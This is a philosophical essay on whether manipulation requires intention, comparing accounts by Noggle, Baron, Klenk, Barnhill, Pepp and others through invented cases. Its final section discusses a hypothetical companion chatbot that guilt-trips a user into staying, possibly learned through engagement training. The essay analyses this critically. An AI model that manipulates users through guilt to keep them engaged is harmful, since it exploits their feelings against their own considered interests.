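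If Janice would still endorse the trip after reading the travel advice, checking her savings and thinking about it for a fortnight, then Mike's words were manipulative on both weekends. But if checking her savings would have persuaded her to cancel, Mike got her to make a choice she would have endorsed anyway. His words were then not manipulative with respect to that choice, even on the weekend when he planned them. The same goes for the nurse if her patient would, on reflection, want to take his medicine. Tarsney can say that Mike deceived Janice if he gave her a false idea of how dangerous Brazil is. If he made her feel guilty without giving her any false belief, neither definition applies to him.

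The definition also applies to honest mistakes. A stranger who tells you in good faith that the last train leaves at eleven, when it leaves at ten, moves you away from the choice you would endorse. Tarsney, who calls deception and manipulation forms of misleadingness, has a reason to accept this result for AI systems, because a system that persuades people to buy a harmful product is dangerous whatever goes on inside it. But applied to people, the definition would count many who are merely mistaken as manipulators.

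### Mud and a stranger's face

In *Manipulative Machines* (2022), Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken, Matthew McKeever and Eliot Michaelson press this objection with cases in which nobody says anything. In one, someone mistakes a streak of mud for a crack. If the mud were on the wall of a house, it might put her off buying a sound building. The mud would then have given her a false belief and led her to a worse choice without manipulating her.

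Their other case involves a person. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), a short article restating their view, describes Daniel, who has been sober for three months and has recently left a destructive relationship in which he and his partner drank too much. At dinner with friends he sees a stranger who looks very like his former partner, and he is overwhelmed by a desire to get drunk. The stranger's face has influenced his desires without engaging his judgement. Yet the stranger has not manipulated him, and may never have noticed him.

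Barnhill and Tarsney can exclude both cases on technicalities. Harrison takes "directly" in Barnhill's definition to mean by saying or doing something, and Tarsney's definition covers only statements. But we can change the story to meet these conditions. If the stranger laughs at a joke and the laugh reminds Daniel of his former partner, the stranger has done something. If the stranger asks the waiter for the wine list and Daniel recognises the voice, the stranger has also made a statement. The stranger still isn't manipulating anybody in either version.

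An intention requirement would immediately exclude mud and strangers. A definition without one needs another way to distinguish manipulation from bad luck.

### Being manipulated as a result of injustice

In a 2022 chapter, Klenk distinguishes manipulating from being manipulated and defines the second in moral terms. He keeps his earlier account of manipulators, on which they don't choose their methods in order to reveal reasons. But he proposes that a person's behaviour, including their beliefs, desires and emotions, is manipulated if and only if, and because, an injustice explains it in the relevant sense. An injustice is a violation of somebody's rights or entitlements.

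Klenk tests this by changing the story of Othello. If Othello suspected Desdemona because of a bad dream, his behaviour would be tragic but not manipulated. If Desdemona really had been unfaithful, his belief would be true, but he could still complain about how Iago had led him to it. If Iago turned out to be a cyborg, Othello's state of mind would seem flawed in just the same way. Klenk concludes that a person can be manipulated by something that has no intentions, and that there may be manipulated people without manipulators.

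The definition correctly excludes the mud and the stranger, since neither violates anybody's rights. It also excludes Janice's mother, who was entitled to tell a friend on the telephone that she was frightened.

The answer then depends on which explanations are relevant. Klenk takes an example from the philosopher David Enoch, in which kidnappers hold a woman in a cellar that contains almost nothing but a piano. She starts playing to pass the time and comes to love it. She wouldn't have come to love it without the kidnapping, but her love of the piano isn't manipulated. Klenk argues that this is because she would also have developed it in similar circumstances without the injustice, such as a long stay in a house with a piano and nothing else to do.

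This test counts some cases as manipulation that are not. Suppose a thief snatches a woman's bag, and she is furious and calls the police. Her fury depends on the injustice, since she would not have felt it if she had lent the bag to a friend, but nobody has manipulated her into being angry. Klenk's own example has a similar problem. The political theorist Langdon Winner described underpasses whose low height kept certain groups from reaching attractive recreation areas. Klenk says that if all citizens are entitled to use the beach, the architecture manipulates those it keeps away. It seems more accurate to say that the underpasses exclude them. They may see exactly why they can't get to the beach, and may want to go as much as ever.

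A better example of his is Vasanti, an Indian woman described by the philosopher Martha Nussbaum. After years of abuse by her husband, Vasanti came to think of the abuse as a normal part of marriage. The injustice changed what she believes and wants, and it isn't far-fetched to say that something has manipulated her. But the example suggests that the damage to her judgement matters at least as much as the injustice.

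Klenk also argues that people are responding to injustice when they recognise manipulation. In an unpublished experiment with Xun Liu and Jeff Hancock, participants agreed that cases such as Othello's were manipulation, but disagreed about whether the victims had been deceived, harmed, played or unconsciously influenced. Klenk concedes that everyone could be right if several conditions were each enough for manipulation, but he assumes a single condition because he thinks a simpler theory is more likely to be correct. If that condition were one of those four, many people would be wrong about what manipulation is, which Klenk thinks is unlikely because evolution has made us fairly good at knowing when someone is cheating us. But people can recognise things, such as faces, without being able to say how. And if injustice is the real answer, the participants who gave other answers were still wrong.

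Finally, the definition sometimes still depends on motives. Klenk accepts that some of the relevant injustices are trivial. When flirting manipulates someone, he says, the injustice is the manipulative behaviour itself. To know whether there was an injustice, we must first know whether the flirt acted manipulatively, which on Klenk's account depends on why the flirt chose that method. The same applies to Mike. Whether Janice was manipulated on the unplanned weekend depends on whether her father wronged her, which depends on whether he was trying to show her a reason.

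### The explanatory condition

Pepp and her co-authors use causes where Klenk uses rights. As they put it in the Cardiff University article, a feature or a piece of behaviour is manipulative only if:

- it tends to influence others in ways that bypass their rational decision-making; and
- its presence is partly explained by its tendency to influence them in this way.

The first condition alone would include the stranger, because his face tends to have this effect on people like Daniel. The second excludes him, because Daniel's likely reaction is not why the stranger looks the way he does. Similarly, the mud's resemblance to a crack is not why it is on the wall, since it would have been there even if everyone had seen at once that it was mud.

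The effects of past behaviour can explain why someone behaves in a similar way now. A child who got a biscuit by whining yesterday is more likely to whine today. Effects can also explain behaviour through people's aims, since people often do things because they expect them to work. Habits, imitation and competition can link behaviour to its effects in the same way without anyone expecting the behaviour to work.

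The condition applies clearly to Joan, whose expensive presents make her relatives feel guilty. If her presents grew more expensive over the years because guilty relatives came to visit, then giving them is manipulative, even if she has no aim at all. If she gives everyone lavish presents simply because she loves shopping, it isn't manipulative, though her relatives could feel just as guilty.

This view also separates Wood's market examples into manipulative and non-manipulative ones. The sweets are beside the tills because children scream for them there and parents give in, so the layout is manipulative even though no manager planned it. The price of coffee rose because of the frost, and would have risen just as much if every customer had been perfectly rational, so the price rise isn't manipulative. On this view, Wood was right that a market can manipulate people without a manipulator,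 but not every market influence on what people buy is manipulation.

### Three notifications

An invented example shows what the condition adds. A company makes an app for learning Spanish. Its software puts together three reminders from stock phrases and sends each to 10,000 users:

- "Your next lesson is ready" gets 400 clicks.
- "Ten minutes today will keep your Spanish fresh" gets 500.
- "We waited for you all day. Did you forget us?" gets 900.

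The software then sends everyone the third reminder, which no employee has read. Let's assume it works by making people feel guilty about neglecting an app, a feeling they would find ridiculous if they thought about it.

A second company has the same three reminders but never counts clicks. Its software picks one at random, which happens to be the one the first company uses. Its users read the same words, feel the same guilt and click just as often. Under the explanatory condition, the first company's reminder is manipulative and the second's is not.

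Where something came from often determines what it is. A rock that the wind has worn into the shape of a face is not a portrait, however good the likeness. So the two cases may deserve different verdicts, though this would surprise two friends who compared their phones. But the example shows that Pepp and her co-authors no longer define manipulation by the influence alone, since the influence is identical and only its history differs.

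The first company's case also produces an odder result. During the test, 10,000 people received the third reminder because the software was trying every message it had, not because the reminder caused guilt, so it didn't manipulate them. A week later, everyone else received the same reminder because it had worked, so they were manipulated. One could reply that the company runs such tests to find messages that work, but that explains the two harmless reminders just as well.

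### Does the software select for guilt?

Although the software records only clicks, guilt can help explain why it kept the third reminder. If guilt led users to click, and the software kept the reminder because of those clicks, then guilt is part of the explanation. By contrast, if the reminder also made some users melancholy without affecting whether they clicked, that side effect would not help explain why the software kept it.

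But whether the software kept the third reminder because of guilt depends on how many of the clicks came from guilt. If 450 of the 900 people clicked only because they felt guilty, the reminder would have got 450 clicks without them, fewer than the second reminder's 500, and the software would not have kept it. If only 300 people clicked because of guilt, the reminder would still have got 600 clicks without them, and the software would have kept it anyway.

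In the second version, the reminder's presence is "partly explained" by guilt if contributing to the winning score is enough, but not if only what changes the outcome counts. On the lenient reading, a useful reminder becomes manipulative as soon as a few people click on it out of guilt. But a reminder that makes hundreds of people feel guilty isn't manipulative on the strict reading, provided it would have won without their clicks. The company can't tell the two versions apart by its results, because both get 900 clicks, so it would have to find out why people clicked.

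The Cardiff University article has its own hypothetical example that raises the same difficulty. An engineer at Instagram builds an algorithm to suggest videos and advertisements that users will find interesting, and measures their interest by how long they watch and how often they click. To the engineer's surprise, the algorithm learns to show Americans extreme right-wing videos urging insurrection, along with advertisements for guns. Some viewers are sympathetic, and others are repelled but can't look away. Pepp and her co-authors say that the algorithm shows these videos partly because they get people to watch more of them than they would rationally have chosen to. That is plausible for the repelled viewers. But if the sympathetic viewers' watching had been enough by itself to make the algorithm settle on these videos, it would again be unclear whether the repelled viewers' reaction helps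 explain why it shows them.

### Babies and sirens

A baby's cry is a harder test. Babies presumably cry as they do because crying has long brought adults to them, so the cry seems to meet the second condition. Whether it meets the first depends on what "bypass" means. A father who gets up at the cry before he is fully awake has not deliberated. If acting without deliberation is enough, the cry is manipulative, although hardly anyone would call a newborn manipulative.

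On this definition, an ambulance siren would be manipulative too. It is loud and unpleasant because such sounds get drivers to move aside before they have time to think. Yet the siren helps drivers do what they have good reason to do, and the cry does the same for those who hear it if the baby is hungry. Tarsney, criticising a different definition, points out that an influence can work through intuition and still lead people to wise choices. Pepp and her co-authors could avoid counting the siren and the cry as manipulative by requiring that the influence make people's responses worse, and not merely faster or less reflective.

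That change would exclude the hungry baby's crying, but perhaps not all crying by babies. If babies evolved to cry more than they need to because exhausted parents then give them more, some crying exists because it makes people overreact. One could accept that such crying is manipulative but deny that the baby is a manipulator, just as a shop's layout can be manipulative even if nobody intended it to be. It is still strange to call a newborn's crying manipulative, though less so in this case than when the baby is crying from hunger.

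The change also brings back the problem of finding a standard for judging a response worse. Noggle, Barnhill and Tarsney each use a different one. The explanatory condition can't replace such a standard, because it can be used to identify which bad influences are accidental only once we know which influences are bad.

### An intention under another name?

The explanatory condition may amount to an intention requirement. If Joan gives presents because they make people feel guilty, it is natural to say that at some level she is trying to make them feel guilty. Some definitions make this connection explicit. Under a 2023 definition by Micah Carroll and colleagues, an AI system manipulates people if it acts as if it were pursuing an incentive to change them intentionally and covertly. Tarsney replies that a system might consistently push people in one direction even though its behaviour as a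 whole doesn't look like the pursuit of anything.

An act can meet one of the two requirements and fail the other. Suppose an uncle sighs heavily at every family lunch to make his niece feel guilty, but she has never noticed, and nobody else would feel guilty either. He intends to lead her astray, so he acts manipulatively by Noggle's definition, but his sighs don't tend to influence anyone and so fail the first part of the explanatory condition.

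The notification software is an imperfect example of the reverse case. It had no intentions, but the people who installed it wanted clicks, so somebody was aiming to influence the users. Chain letters are a purer example. Suppose a letter wishing people luck is copied thousands of times, and careless copying gradually turns "good luck to all who share this" into a warning that those who don't will suffer. Frightened readers copy the warning more often than other readers copy the kinder version, until only the warning is left. None of these readers needs to want to frighten anyone, and most just want to be safe. The threat remains in the letter because it frightens people into copying it, so it is manipulative under the explanatory condition.

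Like requiring an aim, the condition excludes accidents, and we look for similar evidence in both cases. To find out whether Joan wanted her relatives to feel guilty, we asked how her presents would change if the guilt stopped bringing visits. We can ask the same about the reminder and the letter. An aim can explain why an influence would change if it stopped working, but so can other things.

The two accounts still differ about people who do have aims. For Noggle, Mike manipulates Janice only if he wants her to feel guiltier than he thinks she should. Under the explanatory condition, it is enough that he keeps going because of her excessive guilt. If he repeats himself on the unplanned weekend because she looks more wretched each time and seems about to give in, his behaviour meets the condition, even though he thinks her guilt is fair. His behaviour doesn't meet it if he is only venting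 his fears and would have gone on in the same way if she had shrugged them off.

Noggle's sincere racist can meet the condition too. If over the years he has dropped the passages that did not move his audiences and kept the ones that terrified them, their unwarranted fear helps explain what he now says. His speech is then manipulative, even though he believes it. To discover this, he would have to ask which passages he would have kept if his audiences had been harder to frighten. Examining his intentions would not reveal it, although Noggle hoped people could discover that they were manipulating others that way.

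## Which definition handles the disputed cases best?

All five kinds of definition imply that Mike manipulates Janice on the weekend he planned in the car. They disagree about most of the other cases. To compare them, we need one version of each:

- Intention to lead astray: Noggle's definition of 1996.
- Minimal intention: Baron's proposal, an aim to influence combined with too little concern about the means.
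- Indifference: Klenk's current definition, applied to people who aim to influence someone.
- Influence alone: a simplified form of Barnhill's 2014 definition, covering any influence that makes someone's beliefs, desires or emotions worse by an objective standard.
- Influence plus explanation: the two conditions of Pepp and her co-authors.

In the table, an asterisk marks a verdict that a defender of that kind of definition has given. The other verdicts are inferred from the wording of the definitions. "Unclear" means the answer depends on a fact missing from the story or on a question the definition leaves open.

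| Case | Intention to lead astray | Minimal intention | Indifference | Influence alone | Influence plus explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mike's planned guilt trip | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes* | Yes |
| Mike's unplanned weekend | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Janice's mother truthfully says she is worried | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| The racist who believes his own speech | No* | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Unclear |
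| Joan's extravagant presents | Unclear | Yes* | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Mark's threat over lunch | No | Yes | Yes* | No | No |
| James's arguments against God | Unclear | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The barrister's sound arguments | No | Unclear | Yes | No | No |
| The chain letter that became a threat | No | No | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| The stranger who resembles Daniel's former partner | No | No | No | Yes | No* |
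| A newborn crying from hunger | No | No | No | No | Unclear |

### What each defender must accept

Noggle's definition never implies that someone is a manipulator when this would be absurd, but its defenders must say that Mike on the unplanned weekend, the sincere racist and Mark are not manipulators. This is easiest to accept for the racist, since we have other words for what is wrong with him. It is hardest to accept for Mark, because he uses emotional blackmail, one of ten tactics that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says could reasonably be called manipulation. Defenders need a very good reason for leaving it out.

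Baron's proposal gives the most natural answers about people, but partly because it is vague. A man who sincerely believes he is warning his neighbours has too little concern for them if concern includes checking whether the danger is real, but not if it only means wishing them well. The barrister raises the same difficulty, because she is content to use whatever works but does nothing disrespectful to the jury. A more precise definition of "too little concern" would give definite answers about these cases, and some of those answers might be unwelcome.

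Her defenders must also accept that the chain letter isn't manipulative, since nobody who copies it needs to be trying to frighten anyone. An argument of Baron's, reported by Jongepier and Klenk in *Online manipulation*, may make this easier to accept. She imagines someone apologising for having manipulated you and adding that they didn't mean to, didn't realise it and would never have done it had they known. The apology sounds odd, which suggests that manipulation can't be wholly unintentional. But Joan could naturally say, "I see now that I was trying to make you feel guilty." The first apology probably sounds odd because the speaker claims to have had no relevant aim at all, whereas it is much more ordinary to apologise for not having noticed one's aim.

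The barrister is the main problem for defenders of the indifference account, but another case, described by Cohen, could also be a problem for them. A couple on a first date soon realise they are badly matched. To avoid both silence and personal questions, they discuss abstract ideas, and each goes home with a few new beliefs based on bad arguments. Cohen thinks neither manipulated the other, because they were cooperating to get through the evening. He offers the case as an objection to a definition of Gorin's, but it may also count against Klenk's. Each person on the date wants the other to feel less awkward, and chooses arguments because they fill the time, not because they reveal reasons. Klenk could accept that this is manipulation and call it harmless, as he does with bantering friends. But the more often he has to say this, the less his definition has to do with what people usually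 complain about when they complain of manipulation.

The influence-alone definition does worst. It implies that a truthful mother and a stranger having dinner are manipulators, and that Mark and James are not. Barnhill's own wording would exclude the case of the stranger's face, but not that of a stranger who laughs. Adding the explanatory condition corrects the verdicts on the mother and the stranger, but not those on Mark and James, because the definition still requires something wrong in how the target responds. Carola responds sensibly to a frightening threat, and Jacques follows good arguments.

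A defender of either influence-centred definition could say that Mark coerces Carola, and that James persuades his cousin Jacques for a wicked purpose. But Cohen agrees with Gorin that James manipulates Jacques, and thinks James's ulterior motive makes it manipulation. The barrister has an ulterior motive too, but everyone in court knows what it is, so the jurors can allow for it. Jacques can't allow for James's interest in the inheritance if he doesn't know about it. This suggests that James seems manipulative partly because he conceals his motive. Under either influence-centred definition, that concealment would matter only if it made Jacques's thinking worse.

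### What the verdicts are worth

Counting the correct answers in each column would not tell us which definition is best, because philosophers invented many of these cases as counterexamples to a particular definition. Klenk uses the Mark case against Noggle, and Pepp and her co-authors use the stranger case against definitions based only on the influence. Adding five more accidents to the table would make the influence-alone definition look much worse, and adding five more cases of emotional blackmail would do the same to Noggle's.

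It would help to know how people outside philosophy use the word "manipulative", but no experiments seem to have tested whether they apply it to influence that nobody intended. For now, the verdicts on unintended influence rest on philosophers' judgements.

One could give half the participants the planned weekend and the other half the unplanned one, and ask both groups whether Mike manipulated his daughter, Janice. But the results might be hard to interpret. In a well-known experiment by Joshua Knobe, participants read about a company chairman who starts a new programme for profit and says he doesn't care at all how it affects the environment. When the programme harmed the environment, most participants said that he had harmed it intentionally. When it helped, most denied that he had helped intentionally. People who disapprove of Mike might therefore say that he manipulated Janice, but also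 that he meant her to feel too guilty, even if they were told he didn't. Their answers would then fit Noggle's definition as well as Baron's. Participants who said that Mike manipulated her without meaning her to feel too guilty would be the informative ones.

Philosophers' own judgements are not obviously better evidence. *Online manipulation* mentions the worry that they reflect the outlook of people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. This matters particularly for guilt trips, because even families in the same society differ on how much a daughter should care about frightening her parents. Anyone who thinks Janice's guilt was appropriate will see nothing wrong with her response on either weekend.

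### Is there a definition to find?

The definitions may keep running into counterexamples because no exact set of conditions defines manipulation. Ackerman argued in 1995 that "manipulation" has what the philosopher William Alston called combinatorial vagueness. A term is vague in this way if many conditions bear on whether it applies, but we can't sharply separate the combinations that are enough from those that aren't. Ackerman's conditions include deception, pressure, unethicalness and shrewdness. Shrewdness involves some planning, so on her view the planned weekend would have a feature that the unplanned one lacks, but this wouldn't settle whether the unplanned one is manipulation.

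Some uses of the word "manipulation" seem to have little in common. The encyclopedia describes a case of Joel Rudinow's in which a malingerer wants a bed in a psychiatric ward. He pretends to be suicidal in front of a police officer, who takes him to hospital and asks for him to be admitted. The psychiatrist isn't fooled, but hospital rules oblige her to admit anyone the police bring in as suicidal. The malingerer seems to have manipulated her as well as the officer, but she has no false belief or misplaced emotion, and she is doing what the rules require. Noggle's definition and both influence-centred ones depend on a fault in her thinking, and there isn't one. The malingerer certainly acted with an intention, though. If the rules had forced her to admit a patient because of an honest misunderstanding, nobody would have manipulated her.

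Jongepier and Klenk point out that we can study manipulation even if its boundaries are vague. They adapt a remark by the philosopher Sophie Grace Chappell that geologists study mountains without an agreed line between mountains and hills. There are clear cases of manipulation, such as Iago's, and we can ask what they have in common and how far other cases resemble them. They also conclude that if no single feature is common to all manipulation, there can't be one moral reason that counts against all of it.

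The comparison with mountains also shows a limit to Ackerman's argument. Nobody can say exactly how high a mountain must be, but every mountain is higher than the land around it. So a vague concept can have a necessary condition, and an aim to influence might be one for manipulation even if the rest of the concept is vague.

Cohen's 2025 book develops the idea further. He treats manipulation as a cluster concept, for which no single criterion is necessary and an example becomes more typical the more criteria it meets. Cohen gives ten:

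- the kind of intention the influencer has;
- how intense that intention is;
- getting into the target's head;
- exploiting a psychological vulnerability;
- bypassing or subverting rational control;
- a lack of transparency;
- the effect on the target;
- whether the influencer acts for his or her own sake;
- making the target a pawn in a grand plan;
- a situation in which we would not expect much influence of this sort.

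According to the encyclopedia, the metaphor of operating a person like a mechanism connects the items on the list. Cohen has in mind an intention to influence someone in this mechanical way.

Iago meets nearly all ten criteria. On the unplanned weekend, Mike plays on his daughter's guilt for his own sake and leaves her miserable, but he has no plan and she can clearly see what he wants. Cohen can call this a less typical example of manipulation than the planned weekend without having to decide that only one of them is manipulation. On his account, an intention to lead astray would make a case more clearly manipulative, but manipulation would not require it, because other features can make up for its absence.

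However, before he introduces his criteria, Cohen says that manipulative actions are a subset of actions aimed at influencing people, and calls this "more or less uncontroversial". Wood and Pepp and her co-authors would disagree. If Cohen is right, the chain letter is excluded without consulting the list, because nobody's action has the relevant aim. So even a philosopher who rejects definitions can keep one requirement about the manipulator's mind, and this requirement is close to Baron's.

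Cohen supports his scepticism with two versions of a story. David hopes that Dina's friend will come to a party, and knows that the friend probably will if Dina does. In the first version, Dina asks him whether she should go, and he truthfully tells her that she would meet people who could help her career. In the second, Dina is attracted to David, he knows it, and he approaches her with the same advice. Cohen thinks that David manipulates her only in the second version. He argues that Gorin's definition doesn't mention who started the conversation, so we need a prior sense of what manipulation is to apply the definition correctly.

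But the two versions differ in more than who spoke first. Suppose Dina is attracted to David and asks him for advice, and he answers warmly, knowing she will wrongly take it as a sign of interest. This seems manipulative, although she started the conversation. If she isn't attracted to him and he calls her with useful advice, there is little to object to. The false hope appears to explain our reactions better than who spoke first, and Noggle's definition can handle it, because under that definition David acts manipulatively if he is trying to give her a belief he knows is mistaken.

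A more serious problem is that the cluster view can't settle the disputes we started with. Cohen doesn't give the criteria fixed weights. He thinks we recognise manipulation by a kind of perception, which determines which combinations of criteria qualify. If one person sees manipulation in Mike's unplanned weekend and another sees only a worried father, each can point to some of the ten criteria. Cohen might reply that reasonable people should differ on a case like this. That may be true, but it doesn't help Janice if she wants to know whether her father manipulated her.

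### Can ethics do without a definition?

Barnhill may not need a definition of manipulation to assess the disputed cases. In her chapter in Jongepier and Klenk's 2022 collection, she examines complaints about political influence online. Journalists and researchers complain that various people have manipulated voters, as well as public opinion, social networks and elections. Barnhill isn't sure what they mean, except that they disapprove. She recommends identifying the feature of the influence that prompted the charge and then asking whether influence with that feature is a problem.

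One of Barnhill's examples is the use of fake accounts. A message may be more persuasive if it seems to come from a fellow voter rather than a foreigner. Thousands of fake accounts can also make a candidate look popular, which may win him real supporters, and can make an extreme opinion seem common. We can object to these tactics because they misrepresent who is speaking and how many people agree, without first asking whether they fit Noggle's definition. Barnhill still thinks philosophical accounts of manipulation are useful because they draw attention to different ways an influence may be bad, but she warns against spending too much effort on deciding which cases they cover.

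We could say that Mike hid his real objection, went on long after he had made his point, and used Janice's love for her mother to get his way. Those are serious criticisms, and each is true or false regardless of what "manipulation" means. Some of them still involve intention. "Hid" implies that he was keeping something back, whereas a father could go on too long without noticing. So the question about intention becomes several smaller questions that are easier to answer.

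Sophie Gibert defends a similar position on different grounds. In a 2023 paper discussed in the encyclopedia, she argues that the fact that an act is manipulation never makes it wrong. On her view, when manipulation is wrong, it is wrong because it infringes some other right, so we can answer the important moral questions without defining manipulation. According to the encyclopedia, to defend this view she would have to show that every clearly wrongful case infringes a right that we have independent reason to believe in.

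The planned guilt trip is a good test. Mike may not have lied to Janice, and he took nothing that belonged to her. It is hard to see why we should believe she has a right that her father not work on her guilt unless we already think guilt trips are wrongful manipulation. Gibert would do better to find a broader right, such as one against certain kinds of interference with one's thinking. She would then have to say whether someone can infringe this right by accident, as a walker can trespass without knowing it, and that is very close to the question about intention she hoped to avoid.

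The encyclopedia distinguishes philosophers like Ackerman and Cohen, who think no definition is possible, from those like Barnhill and Gibert, who think we can often manage without one. Someone could accept the second view and still believe that a correct definition exists, but that finding it isn't worth the trouble for most practical purposes.

### Choosing a concept for a purpose

Pepp and her co-authors suggest we could instead ask what we want the concept of manipulation for, and adjust it accordingly. In the Cardiff University article, they explain that we want to know where to place responsibility for manipulation and the harm it does, and to prevent some of it. They think an intention-free concept would help with this. But the same definition may not suit all of the concept's uses.

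Blame depends on what people were trying to do and how much they cared about others. The encyclopedia gives an example from outside the debate about definitions. Jones and a rival are travelling to the same job interview in a packed underground train, where passengers keep bumping into each other. Jones deliberately bumps his rival out of the door just as it closes. The rival would have been just as late if the crowd had pushed him out by accident, but then nobody would have been to blame. If we want "manipulator" to be an accusation of this kind, the definition must require at least Baron's aim and lack of concern. Requiring an intention to lead astray would excuse self-centred people too easily.

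Someone who wants to protect the people being influenced will care less about motives. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation if they hear that 90 per cent of patients survive it than if they hear that 10 per cent die. A surgeon may always mention survival because her own teacher did. If this leads a patient to agree to an operation he would otherwise refuse, he has as much reason to complain about his decision as if she had chosen the words to sway him. Klenk's distinction between being manipulated and acting manipulatively is useful here because it lets us worry about the patient without accusing the surgeon. But a definition based only on influence might cover too much even for protecting patients, because the surgeon has to mention one of the figures first.

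The explanatory condition has a practical advantage for preventing bad influences. An influence that exists because it works is likely to persist, spread and change when people learn to resist it. The threat in the chain letter may well become more frightening as people stop passing on the dull versions, whereas the stranger's face won't become better at making Daniel want a drink. So even someone who doubts that the letter is literally manipulative has a reason to monitor it more closely than an accidental influence.

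Designers need a different definition. Suppose a gym's joining form has the box for a twelve-month contract already ticked because somebody made a mistake on the template years ago. Maria wants to join for one month, doesn't notice the tick and signs. The manager has never looked at the form, so it would be unfair to call him a manipulator, but Maria should still be able to get out of the contract. If the owners have kept this form and dropped others because it brings in more money, we also have reason to expect the same tick at their other branches.

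A designer updating the form doesn't know what Maria would want on reflection, and he has to decide before he can see how many people regret signing. But he can ask himself why he is leaving the box ticked. If the only answer is that it sells more contracts, he is being indifferent in Klenk's sense, and he can untick it. The breadth of Klenk's definition matters less here than it did for the barrister, because a designer who follows an overly strict rule loses a few sales, whereas an overly broad accusation wrongs the person accused.

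The obvious objection is that all this changes the subject. A fishing authority might find it convenient to count whales as fish, but that wouldn't tell us whether a whale is a fish. Likewise, someone who asks whether manipulation requires an intention wants to know about manipulation, not about a new concept with the same name.

Pepp and her co-authors could reply that meanings have always shifted to suit people's needs. According to Cohen, the first recorded English use of "manipulation" for controlling people psychologically dates from 1828, and before that the word referred to handling things. If speakers could extend the word to controlling people, they can presumably extend it again to things that have no intentions, such as chain letters. The disagreement about unintended influence may also show that usage hasn't settled, in which case a new definition would have less of an established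 meaning to depart from.

This reply is reasonable about the word's meaning, but it doesn't address its moral force. As the encyclopedia notes, we typically call an influence manipulation partly to condemn it. If a company adopts an intention-free definition and then announces that one of its clerks manipulated customers, almost everyone will still take this as an accusation against the clerk. It would be safer to say that the form misled customers, and to reserve "manipulator" for people who were at least trying to influence someone.

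## What does each definition imply about the outputs of AI systems?

Leila has been chatting for half an hour with a companion app, in which a language model plays a friend. She types that she has an early start and is going to bed. The app replies, "Already? I'll just sit here in the dark until you're back." Leila feels guilty and stays another twenty minutes. Let's assume she would find her guilt ridiculous if she thought about it, because nobody is sitting in the dark.

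The reply could have come about in at least three ways:

- Written: a manager added a line to the model's instructions, telling it to make users feel guilty about leaving.
- Learned: the company trained the model to produce the kinds of reply after which users had kept chatting. Guilt-inducing replies had done well, so they became common. Nobody at the company asked for them or noticed them.
- Chance: the company trained the model to say goodbye politely. But language models usually choose their words partly at random, and this once a very unlikely series of choices produced the plea.

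### The same goodbye with three histories

In the table, "yes" means that somebody or something manipulates Leila. The definitions are the five from the previous section.

| Definition | Written | Learned | Chance | What the answer turns on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intention to lead astray | Yes | No, unless the model has the intention itself | No | Whether anyone wants Leila to feel guiltier than they think she should |
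| Minimal intention | Yes | Yes | No | Whether anyone wants her to stay and cares too little how |
| Indifference | Yes | Yes | No | Whether the reply is there to keep her and not to show her a reason to stay |
| Influence alone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Whether her guilt is excessive |
| Influence plus explanation | Yes | Yes | No | Whether guilt helps explain why the app gives such replies |

The written reply is the easy case, because the manager manipulates Leila and uses the model as he might use a letter. Noggle's 1996 definition still requires him to think the guilt is unwarranted. Like the sincere zealot, a manager who believed that users owe their chatbots company would not meet that requirement, but such managers must be rare.

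In the learned case, nobody at the company wanted Leila to feel guilty. The managers did want users to stay, and they rewarded whatever kept them there without asking how it worked, which is roughly what Baron means by aim and recklessness. None of them was thinking of Leila, but people can aim to influence whoever comes along, as when someone turns a road sign the wrong way. Under the explanatory condition, the answer is "yes" only if guilt made enough earlier users stay that it helps explain what the model learned.

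Only the definition based on influence alone counts the chance reply as manipulation. On the others it is a malfunction, however bad Leila feels.

Real cases will often fit none of these histories. A model can write clingy goodbyes even if nobody instructed it to or trained it on engagement, because it learned to write from human text, some of it by clingy people. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes this kind of imitation as the simplest way for manipulation to arise in language models. If a lonely character would probably say such a thing, the plea isn't a fluke. It is less clear whether the guilt it causes helps explain why the model wrote it. People write messages like this partly because guilt works on those who love them, and the model reproduces the pattern, much as shops copied the sweets beside the tills. But a novelist may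 write a clingy goodbye only to show what a character is like. The longer the chain of copying, the harder it is to say that the reply is there because it makes people feel guilty.

Almost none of the facts in the last column appear in the conversation. Someone with only a transcript could apply the influence-alone definition after asking Leila how guilty she felt. They would need the company's instructions and training records to apply the other definitions.

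### Who manipulates Leila if nobody planned it?

In the 2026 revision of his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Noggle considers an algorithm that tests different notifications and designs and keeps those that increase some target behaviour. It might end up using influences we would call manipulation if a person had chosen them. He lists several things we could say about such a system, and they apply equally to Leila's app in the learned case.

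We could say that manipulation requires no state of mind, or that it requires intent and the app therefore manipulates nobody. Noggle expects many people to find both answers unappealing. Without some further condition, the first also counts the chance reply as manipulation. The second is easier to accept than it may seem, because denying that the app manipulates Leila doesn't mean approving of it, just as a manufacturer has to recall a faulty heater that fills a house with carbon monoxide even though the heater doesn't murder anyone.

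One compromise is that manipulation in the full sense requires intent, while machines manipulate in a looser sense. Noggle attributes this view to Pepp and her co-authors. He attributes a similar view to the technology ethicist Sven Nyholm, that machines exert "manipulation-like" influences. The two differ slightly, since "the app manipulated Leila" is loosely true on the first view and strictly false on the second. Both views have to specify which similarities to human manipulation matter. If it is enough that the reply reads like a guilt trip and has the same effect, the chance reply is manipulation-like too. If the app must also produce such replies because they work, the compromise depends on something like the explanatory condition.

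On Klenk's definition, technology genuinely manipulates people to the extent that it operates in ways that show no concern for how its influence works. This condition alone covers far too much, because hardly any software shows such concern; the recorded voice in a lift, for example, does not. Klenk needs the other half of his definition, which requires the influence to have the aim or function of affecting people. The learned reply has that function because of training on engagement, but nothing gives it to the chance reply.

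It is hard to say what a concerned app would look like. Suppose the company rewarded only replies that users said the next morning they were glad to have received. Leila would probably get fewer guilt trips. But Klenk might still not be satisfied, because the company would be checking whether users liked the result, and he cares about whether the reply showed them a reason to stay.

Finally, an algorithm might be manipulative simply because its designer did not take enough care to prevent it from treating users manipulatively. This definition fits the learned case well, since the company never looked at what it was rewarding, but it gives strange results elsewhere. Suppose one company runs 50,000 test goodbyes, finds nothing wrong and releases its app, while another releases its app without testing. Each app then produces one plea by chance. Only the second company's app would be manipulative,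 although both users had the same bad luck.

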